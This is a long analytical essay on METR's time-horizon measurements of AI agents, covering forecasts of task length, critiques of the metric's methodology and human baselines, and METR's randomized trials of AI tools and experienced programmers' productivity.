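METR gave models some tasks whose results depend on judgment, because AI could hardly take over AI research without being able to tell whether a research idea is worth pursuing. A program can't easily check an idea's worth the way it can check whether code runs 30 times faster.

In one task, a model designed an AI evaluation for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the result. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". According to Faisal's summary line, no model cleared the bar, although the article itself then gives Opus 5.5 the borderline grade.

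These statements probably reflect two different standards. A design could barely meet a minimum grade and still be of no use to METR, for example because it measured something METR could already measure. On that reading, the best models have improved in a year from plainly inadequate to roughly acceptable, but have yet to produce an evaluation that METR wants to run. That progress is real even if "not one was useful", though a borderline grade does not show that models can do the job.

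The result would also be easier to interpret with a human comparison. Research groups reject many of their own members' ideas, and neither Newsroom America nor Faisal reports how often METR's staff would find a human-designed evaluation useful. Repeated failures by AI models would be much less striking if that rate were one in twenty than if it were one in two.

In the other judgment task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophy was presumably chosen because a model has to recognise a good argument without being able to test it, much as a researcher has to assess a proposal before anyone has done the experiment. But competent philosophers often disagree about whether an argument works, so it is hard to decide which scores are right, and a model whose scores differ from the human ones could have different judgment rather than poor judgment.

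METR can't produce a trend line from these results because there are few such tasks and a person has to grade each answer, which makes hundreds of runs per model impractical. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that these tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, and wants much more research of this kind.

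The gap between the two sorts of task probably comes from AI companies' heavy reliance on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the result immediately, as it can for most programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's main chart uses automatically marked tasks, so it tracks the kind of work where AI is likely to improve fastest.

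### Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026, before she could see any of the year's results, Cotra made a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40.

Those numbers follow closely from METR's doubling times. Opus 4.5 was released about 13 months before the end of 2026, and its time horizon on METR's original task set was 4 hours 49 minutes. With a doubling every 196 days, the record would reach about 20 hours by the end of the year. The 165-day doubling time gives about 25 hours, close to Cotra's median, and the 131-day one gives about 40. METR published the 131-day figure two weeks after she made the forecast. She had raised her median because recent progress looked faster than the long-run trend, but the increase was too small.

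By 5 March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6's time horizon was already half her median forecast, and she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. She was also impressed that, outside METR's tests, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer). These projects would take a person weeks or months, though the agents' results were imperfect. She now guessed that the time horizon on tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, and she doubted that her colleagues could build a set of tasks capable of measuring it.

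With six weeks of the year left, METR's estimate of 40 hours was at the top of the range Ajeya Cotra had forecast in January. Her forecast was too low, but a result at the 80th percentile is not a serious miss. Her March guess now looks too high. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the November pace, so a new model would have to be well above the trend to get there by the end of the year. TH2 may not be a fair test of that guess, because its tasks may be harder for AI than tasks of the same length that Cotra had in mind.

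Her January guess was wrong because she gave too much weight to the long-run trend, and in March she may have given too much to one impressive model. A simple extrapolation at the 131-day pace would have been more accurate than either of her central guesses.

### Month-long tasks by 2030

Booth's statement in TIME that AI could do month-long tasks by 2030 is an extrapolation similar to the one Kwa and colleagues made in 2025 for software tasks at 50% reliability. A working month is about 167 hours, which is about 3.4 doublings from the 16-hour limit of TH1.1. That would take about 24 months at the old pace of doubling every seven months, or about 14 months at a pace of doubling every four.

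| Starting point | Doublings needed | Date at 7 months each | Date at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 3.4 | May 2028 | July 2027 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 2.1 | Early 2028 | July 2027 |
| 1 hour 10 minutes, February 2026 (80% horizon of Opus 4.6) | 7.2 | Spring 2030 | Mid-2028 |

The year 2030 is a cautious estimate of when the 50% time horizon will reach a month. Starting from one working week in November 2026, the horizon would get there by the beginning of 2030 even if its doubling time lengthened to 18 months. The estimate is much less cautious for work that must be done reliably. METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, but the 80% horizon is so much shorter that, doubling every seven months, it would reach a month only in 2030.

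All these dates assume that the line stays straight. METR tested other shapes on models released up to March 2025 and found that steady doubling fitted much better than growth by a constant amount or a curve that rises towards infinity. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and without one nobody can tell from the data where the curve would level off. That is a good reason not to pick an arbitrary ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out.

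The extrapolation leaves out two effects that could change the pace in opposite directions. If part of the recent speed-up came from companies shifting computing power to reinforcement learning, that part should fade once the shift is largely complete. AI that helps to build its successors would speed progress up. METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this estimate as a sign of approaching recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI with less and less human help.

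It also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian found that this was roughly true for tasks longer than half an hour, but their data came from TH1.1 and covered only tasks far shorter than a month.

The hardest assumption to test is that month-long tasks exist in the sense METR needs, because METR doesn't count a set of separate short tasks as one long task. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to split, though its parts affect one another. A month-long project often benefits from being split up, and one that would take a person years nearly always needs a team. Long projects may therefore consist largely of shorter ones.

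If most month-long software projects are like this, agents might manage them before their measured horizon reaches a month. Cotra imagines some agents planning the work and assigning its parts, while others do them and keep records detailed enough that no single agent has to remember the whole project. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size.

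She doubts it would fully work. People on a large project benefit from an overall understanding that written instructions don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and could do far more planning and record-keeping than a human team would tolerate, so she thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

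One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the hours one person would need. A project that would take one programmer a month but a team only four days would then count as a four-day task. The dates in the table would no longer apply, because METR would be measuring how far people can divide the work as well as how much work there is.

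## How far the time horizon reflects real work

According to METR, an AI agent with an eight-hour time horizon could not take over every job. The figure describes tasks, mostly in software, that have clear instructions and automatic marking and that the agent fails half the time. People still use it to judge how soon AI will take over work with none of those features. Critics have disputed both the level of the horizon, meaning the number of hours METR gives for a model, and its rate of growth. Their criticisms have cast much more doubt on the level than on the growth rate.

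### Work other than software

METR researchers compared time horizons across domains in July 2025. METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons differ in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If the range were three orders of magnitude, an agent that could do eight-hour tasks in one field might manage only half-minute tasks in another.

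Similar growth in other domains is good evidence that the trend isn't peculiar to programming. But a time horizon is meaningful only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which isn't always the case. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and questioned whether the measure was sound there. Nguyen and Fithian also cite an April 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

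The time horizon becomes almost arbitrary for work in which success barely depends on task length. Suppose β, which represents that dependence in METR's formula, is 0.1. An agent that succeeds at 55% of one-hour tasks would then have a 50% horizon of about seven and a half hours, while one that succeeds at 45% would have a horizon of eight minutes. Success rates are more informative for this kind of work.

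### How much reliability to ask for

An agent that fails half the time can be useful if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot, but it is not much use for running a payroll. METR therefore also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) posted METR's figures in *tdko's Shortform*, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The previous best at 80% was 20 minutes.

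METR finds that the two horizons follow very similar trends. The gap between them has widened, though, for three models that each held the record:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 |

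In just under a year, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold. The comparison is rough because METR measured Opus 4.6 on a newer task set. The regularisation mistake can't explain the difference, since it made the older 80% horizons too short, and correcting them would make the 80% horizon's growth even smaller. Reliability may therefore be improving more slowly than the 50% horizon suggests, though the comparison covers only three models.

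The 80% figure is also less trustworthy than the 50% figure. METR calls it "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". Both come from the same two-parameter curve, whose top and bottom can't be fitted separately. If an agent gets better at long tasks that it usually fails, the fitted curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the agent hasn't got worse at anything. METR would prefer a more flexible curve but also wanted a method that people could easily understand. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates the error in the 80% horizons at an order of magnitude.

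METR says that measuring a 99% time horizon would require hundreds of nearly flawless tasks, and that they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. It expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble those at 50% and 80%, but that is a guess based on two lines derived from the same curve. A business that needs 99% reliability would do better to test the agent on its own work. It would need about 300 successes in a row to be reasonably sure that the failure rate was below 1%.

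People fail too, and an employer choosing between an agent and a person doesn't need the agent to be perfect. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore replaces the fixed 50% with the success rate of METR's human contractors. The horizon is then the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than they are. Measured this way, it doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and AI reaches human level in roughly 2026 or 2027.

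It is a better question, but I wouldn't put much weight on the answer's precision.

The contractors often failed because they got bored or lacked the right background, so their success rate is easy to beat. The point where their success curve crosses the AI's is also unstable. Both curves are straight lines on a log-odds scale, and when their slopes are nearly equal, a small change in either line moves the crossing point a long way. A doubling time of 1.9 months may reflect this sensitivity as much as improvement in the AI.

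### Tidy tasks and messy work

Kwa and colleagues listed five ways their tasks differ from real ones. A program can grade every task, and none involves working with or against other agents. Few require the agent to economise on a limited resource, few penalise a single mistake, and the environment typically doesn't change unless the agent changes it. The researchers scored the tasks of a minute or longer on 16 "messiness factors" of this kind and found that AI agents did worse on the messier tasks.

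Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, points out that no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He thinks METR should have made this its main result because those tasks are more realistic. The result deserved more attention than it got. But the models all date from early 2025 or before, and a low success rate at one date doesn't show how fast models are improving. Kwa and colleagues found that improvement was not obviously slower on the messier half. Even those tasks can be marked by a program, though, so the finding may not hold for messier work.

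METR has also looked at what automatic marking misses. In August 2025, METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real requests to fix or add something in software projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of them, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be added to the project without changes. The agent often got the core function right, but automatic tests can't check whether other programmers will be able to understand the code.

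With only fifteen submissions, a true success rate of almost one in five could still produce no successes by chance. A later METR study using SWE-bench, a collection of real coding problems, was less damning. It found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests.

If half of the solutions that pass METR's tests were unusable, the time horizon could shrink by much more than half. Opus 4.6 passes the tests on about half of 12-hour tasks, so its real success rate at that length would be about 25%, and its odds of success would fall from 1:1 to 1:3. If the odds fell by the same factor at every length, its 50% horizon would drop from 12 hours to a little under two. That probably overstates the practical loss, since a person can often repair a rejected solution faster than they could write one, and maintainers send back plenty of human code too.

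Longer tasks are likely to make the problem worse. Lee observes that in a real workplace it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. These difficulties are much more common in month-long tasks than in three-minute ones.

Consistent with this, Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by METR's November results on judgment tasks. He and Arvind Narayanan wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which Nguyen and Fithian cite as the opposing view to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid progress. The two views differ largely over how far gains in checkable work carry over to everything else, which MIT Technology Review called the central question, according to Newsroom America. METR's main chart can't show how far they carry over, because every task on it is checkable.

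### Whose hours they are

Witkin is harshest about the people METR timed. METR recruited the 140 engineers behind the HCAST times mainly through its employees' professional networks, and got about three successful times per task. Witkin argues that a few acquaintances of METR's staff can't represent "humans".

He also objects that METR paid them by the hour, which rewarded them for being slow. The bonuses weaken this objection, because they left contractors with no strong incentive to stall, even if the incentive to hurry was weak. Take a contractor on $80 an hour and a task that takes four hours on average. Finishing it earned a bonus of $160, and finishing fastest earned another $320. With four people competing, an average contractor's chance of the speed bonus was worth about $80, the same as the pay for an extra hour. A contractor with other paid work waiting also gained nothing by working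 slowly.

His evidence about expertise is much better, and most of it comes from METR. Staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Across the recordings, people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know. When METR tried problems from its own code repositories, the regular maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors.

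METR accepts that its task times probably overestimate how long an expert takes. Its comparison with a new hire or a freelancer is fair, but people can easily miss it when they see the chart without the accompanying page. A company that wants to know whether an agent can replace an engineer with ten years' experience would need to divide the time horizon by a factor that METR's small experiment suggests could be large.

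Witkin also worries that models have seen some of the answers. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which may have ended up in training data. Of the 35 task families he could identify in the 2025 set, 11 had public solutions and another 10 used public tasks. Memorised answers would inflate the horizons, but they would exaggerate the growth only if newer models had benefited more than older ones. That is possible, though Witkin doesn't measure it.

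### Human time as a measure of difficulty

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. In their simpler model, an AI's chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI's ability, β is the same for every AI, and f converts human time into difficulty. If f is a straight line, this is almost METR's method. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer.

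Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because the resulting curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Both are tenfold increases, so they look identical on METR's chart.

To check that the spline wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways. Their models did better on all 12 than a version of METR's curve with a shared β. That version, which METR (2026) had tried in a research note, did better than METR's published method on 11. The improvement comes largely from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals, but the methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest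 AIs.

A more elaborate version of their model also accounts for how an AI's repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%. Running an agent six times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of six tasks.

The correction matters more for the history of the trend than for current models, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. But they warn that the line could flatten or become steep again beyond 30 hours, where they had no data. METR's newer, longer tasks are in that range.

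By an odd coincidence, their rescaled ability scores α also matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may thus be a good measure of general ability on METR's tasks that happens to be labelled in hours.

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a broader objection on similar grounds. He argues that the time horizon is roughly an exponential function of an AI's total score on METR's tasks, so steady gains in score become exponential growth in hours. Neither scale is the true measure of capability. If capability were proportional to hours, the step from Opus 4.5 (5 hours 20 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

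Lewis is right that "AI is getting exponentially more capable" doesn't follow from the chart. But his argument doesn't undermine the narrower claim that the length of task an AI can do is growing exponentially, because that claim is about hours rather than an underlying capability. The narrower claim is also more useful to anyone deciding which work to hand over to AI, provided the measured hours reflect real work.

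### Work inside OpenAI and Google

Companies that use agents for their own research can check the horizon against real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers how much the company's researchers use coding agents, where the agents still do poorly, and how the company's output of code and experiments has changed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

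If the tasks were of similar length, the drop in success rate between those kinds of work is as large as the drop that a more than fifty-fold increase in task length would produce on a curve like that of Opus 4.6. A manager could learn more from knowing what kind of task an agent faces than from knowing how long it is.

Earlier OpenAI data, from September, also suggest limited autonomy. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Nobody intervenes in METR's tests, so such a task would count as a failure there, even though the researcher got the work done.

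In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that influential forecasts are far too high, using the November figures and Google's figures from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. He calculates that the forecast horizon at 80% success is 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. For the best model available on 1 September, he puts the forecast at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply workplace horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

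The forecast side of Naam's comparison uses an estimate of the horizon METR might have found, rather than a METR measurement. The estimate is converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An error in the conversion would directly change the factor of 33. Naam blames the charts in his title, but his numbers are mainly evidence against extrapolating from them.

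A rough fit of METR's curve to 80% success at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra was a working week, about 18 times as long. The curve's slope, β, is just under 0.6, almost the same as for Opus 4.6. Success therefore falls with task length about as quickly at OpenAI as on METR's tasks, but it starts falling at much shorter lengths.

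Some of the gap may arise because the two organisations count different people's time. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, they will assign far fewer hours to the same work than METR's contractors would need. In METR's repository experiment, maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, so this alone could account for most of the gap, though the experiment was tiny. Messier work and stricter standards probably account for some of it too. Research staff may also give agents tasks that nobody could do, an objection that Naam addresses in an addendum.

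### What survives

Many of these problems move every model's horizon by a similar factor, so they don't change the doubling time. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, for example, the horizons shifted far more than the doubling time did. The horizons of the strongest models on TH1.1 also depended on which tasks were included. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the original estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20.

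Witkin replies that the errors are not uniform. Experts might do long tasks far faster than METR's contractors but save little time on short ones, in which case the real trend would be slower. ErnestScribbler raises a possible bias in the other direction. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors, the long tasks would look too short, and the real trend would be faster. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

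The effect that Witkin's version could have on the trend can be estimated. On TH1.1, the horizon rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every four and a half months. If experts would do the long tasks five times faster and the short ones no faster, the doubling time would be six and a half months. With a ratio of 18, the most extreme METR observed, it would be ten months. That trend is much less dramatic but still very fast, and only an implausibly lopsided error would produce it, so Witkin's conclusion that the graph "cannot be saved" is too strong.

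The evidence therefore supports the claim that the length of self-contained software tasks AI can complete is growing exponentially, with a doubling time of months rather than years. It gives much less support to forecasts of when AI will reach a particular task length. Moss fitted four reasonable models to METR's data and found that they matched past results equally well but produced very different forecasts.

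The level of the horizon deserves far less confidence. A horizon of a working week means that an agent has an even chance of completing a tidy task that would take a capable newcomer a week. The OpenAI figures suggest that such an agent can do closer to a couple of hours of an experienced employee's work than a week of it.

It is still unclear whether the horizon for real work is growing as fast as METR's. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But four months is a short period, and researchers who see their agents improve will probably start giving them harder work, which would hold the success rate down. To separate the agents' improvement from the change in difficulty, OpenAI would have to give its new agents the same tasks it gave the old ones.

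## The study of AI tools and experienced programmers

In METR's time-horizon tests, an AI agent works on a task alone. But in early 2025 most programmers used AI as an assistant that suggested and edited code while they worked, and METR ran a separate experiment to find out whether this saved them time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that programmers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI.

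Barnes is one of the paper's four authors, and her listed contribution is feedback and guidance. All four also co-wrote the 2025 time-horizon paper, so the same people worked on both the chart and the finding that sceptics use against it. That finding is now out of date, since it describes the tools of February to June 2025, and METR's next attempt at the same experiment suggested the opposite.

### How the trial worked

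Sixteen programmers took part, each a regular contributor to a large open-source project (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to). On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The programmers chose their own tasks, listing real bugs to fix and features to add, and split up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI, so the work was fixed before anyone knew the assignment. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished changes, and AI can raise those numbers just by writing longer code. METR ended up with 136 tasks where AI was allowed and 110 where it was not.

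On the "AI allowed" tasks, programmers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks they could use search engines but no generative AI.

The programmers reported their own working times, including any time spent on corrections after code review by another contributor. Self-reports can be unreliable, so METR also collected screen recordings. On the tasks where it could compare the two, METR found a slowdown of 25% using the recordings and 24% using the self-reports.

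Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the formula

log(T) = α + β·A + δ·log(F)

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI. The effect of AI is e^β − 1, so a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The forecast is there to correct for the luck of the draw. The coin happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI against 106 for the rest. A plain comparison of average times would have given a slowdown of 34%.

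### What the programmers believed

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, barely excluding zero. It widens somewhat if the calculation also accounts for which programmers happened to take part. Three quarters of the 16 programmers were slower with AI. The results are decent evidence about this group but weak evidence about programmers in general.

The gap between the result and what people expected is much larger than the slowdown itself:

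| | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The programmers' error is more surprising than the outside experts', because the programmers had just spent weeks using the tools on their own code and still thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time.

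The programmers were reasonably good at judging their work in general, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times the tasks took. They were far too optimistic overall, but they had some sense of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks for which they had predicted the largest savings.

### METR's explanations for the slowdown

The result is odd because using AI was optional. A programmer who noticed that the tool was wasting time could have stopped using it, so the effect should have been zero at worst. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five:

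- **Over-optimism.** People who wrongly believe that a tool is saving them time will keep using it.
- **Familiarity with the code.** AI slowed programmers down more on the kinds of task they already knew well. One programmer who had never used a particular feature before thought AI had saved three hours on it.
- **Large, complex projects.** Programmers complained of stray edits in unrelated parts of the code, which they then had to find and remove.
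- **Unreliable output.** They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half of them said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One spent at least an hour on a problem with AI before throwing everything away and starting again.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** A maintainer may know that a strange-looking line has to stay because old data depends on it. The model doesn't, and it's hard to tell it everything of that sort.

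Three of these concern the setting and would matter much less for someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speed-ups in those cases.

METR found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown, most of which would have meant that the experiment's design had produced it. When AI was allowed, the programmers used it on about 84% of the tasks with usable recordings, and they rarely used it when it wasn't allowed. METR also found a slowdown when it changed the statistical method and the way it measured time. Unfinished tasks, an unfamiliar editor and outdated models didn't seem to explain the result either.

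That leaves ten unclear cases, and the most important is skill. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. METR saw no improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it, but the one person with more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second programmer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had more than 100 hours. With that person's tasks included, the 25% speed-up fell to roughly zero. The paper warns against relying heavily on any of its subgroup results, and this correction supports that warning.

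Programmers may also have accepted slower work because it felt easier, and 69% of them kept using Cursor after the study. They may have done more than the tasks required: they wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Some said the experiment had led them to overuse AI. METR could not determine whether several other factors mattered: the tasks were fairly short, programmers chose the order of their tasks, first drafts needed more correction, people had to wait for the AI, and they got less out of the models than they could have.

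The last unclear explanation was that people who rely heavily on AI might have refused to join a study in which they couldn't use it for half their tasks. METR had seen no sign of this while recruiting, but within a year it had become the main problem.

### The follow-up of February 2026

METR started a second experiment with the latest tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. In the new experiment, 57 programmers worked on more than 800 tasks. Ten had been in the original trial, and the others came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or new.

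| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's result establishes a speed-up on its own. The change from +19% to −18% compares all 16 original programmers with the ten who came back, who may not be typical of the 16.

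METR still thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, partly because of conversations with participants, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Its progress report for the same months makes a stronger claim, that the data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration", though the more cautious wording fits the numbers better.

The study was difficult to run because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and one of the original 16 felt torn about coming back because "I really like using AI!" Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which the coin flip had ruled out AI.

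The refusals don't prove that the tools had become useful, even though people were turning down money to keep them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it admits probably contributed. Most of the programmers in the 2025 trial had kept using Cursor after it had, on average, slowed them down, so attachment to a tool isn't good evidence that it saves time.

### How withheld tasks bias the result

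Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. With AI, eight take 10% longer, or 2 hours 12 minutes, and two take only 30 minutes. The programmer guesses which two these are and leaves them out of the study.

| | Total without AI | Total with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 20 hours | 18 hours 36 minutes | −7% |
| The eight submitted tasks | 16 hours | 17 hours 36 minutes | +10% |

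AI saves this programmer time overall, but the study would find a slowdown. The coin flip makes the comparison fair only for tasks that enter the study, so it can't correct for the ones left out. Programmers who refuse to take part bias the result in the same direction if AI helps them more than it helps those who stay.

The example depends on the programmer guessing correctly. If programmers withheld tasks at random, the estimate would be noisier but not biased. The 2025 trial suggests that their guesses are good enough, because the tasks with the largest predicted savings were the ones on which AI did no harm.

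METR (2026) therefore regards its follow-up estimates as a probable lower bound on the benefit. It thinks the problem affected a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing programmers are likely to be the heaviest users of AI, who matter most for estimating how fast AI research could go.

Time per task was also hard to measure when programmers ran several agents at once. A programmer might set an agent to work on one task, spend the next hour on another, and finish both. If they report an hour for each, the study counts two hours of work when only one passed. If they report only the few minutes spent instructing the agent, the first task appears to take almost no time. Neither answer is clearly wrong, but the study needs a single time for each task.

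### What METR has tried since

Surveys avoid the refusals because respondents don't have to give anything up. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

METR is wary of these answers, and cites its own trial as a reason. Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, during the trial, which found a slowdown. The survey and the trial involved different people doing different work, and value isn't the same as speed, so both results could be right. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions.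 It could find public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

AI can increase speed more than value because it changes which tasks people do, as METR (2026) explains with an example. A programmer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, at an hour each. AI then halves the time needed for code, and the programmer now produces four documents and eight pieces of code a day. The gain is 33% if measured by the old day's work, which would now take six hours, and 50% if measured by the new day's work, which would once have taken 12. The gain in value should be somewhere between the two. The range becomes very wide when AI lets people do in almost no time something they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a minor dataset. Building one in ten minutes instead of two days is an enormous speedup but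 may add very little value.

Company records show a similar gap between code and results. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the firms' output of finished software didn't rise as much. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer, and reviewers sent back more changes. The programmers in METR's trial did much of that checking themselves, so their working time included it.

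METR has also used its staff's conversations with coding agents to estimate how much time the agents save. METR (2026) divided the estimated time a task would take without AI by the time the person spent on it with AI. The time with AI can be approximated from when people typed messages, but the time without it has to be guessed, because nobody did the task that way. The study of experienced programmers used random assignment to avoid relying on such a guess.

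METR's newest design keeps the random assignment but gives everyone AI. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody has to work without AI, and participants can't withhold tasks because there is only one. However, the pilot can't show whether either model beats working alone, and a single task with an easily measured result is very different from five years' work on a million lines of code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied instead on the company's internal evidence to assess the pace of research there.

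### Whether the two findings conflict

Barnes is proud of publishing evidence that points "in very different directions", but she told TIME that the slowdown and the rising time horizon conflict less than they seem to. One way to test her claim is to compare the trial's result with what we would have expected from the time horizon.

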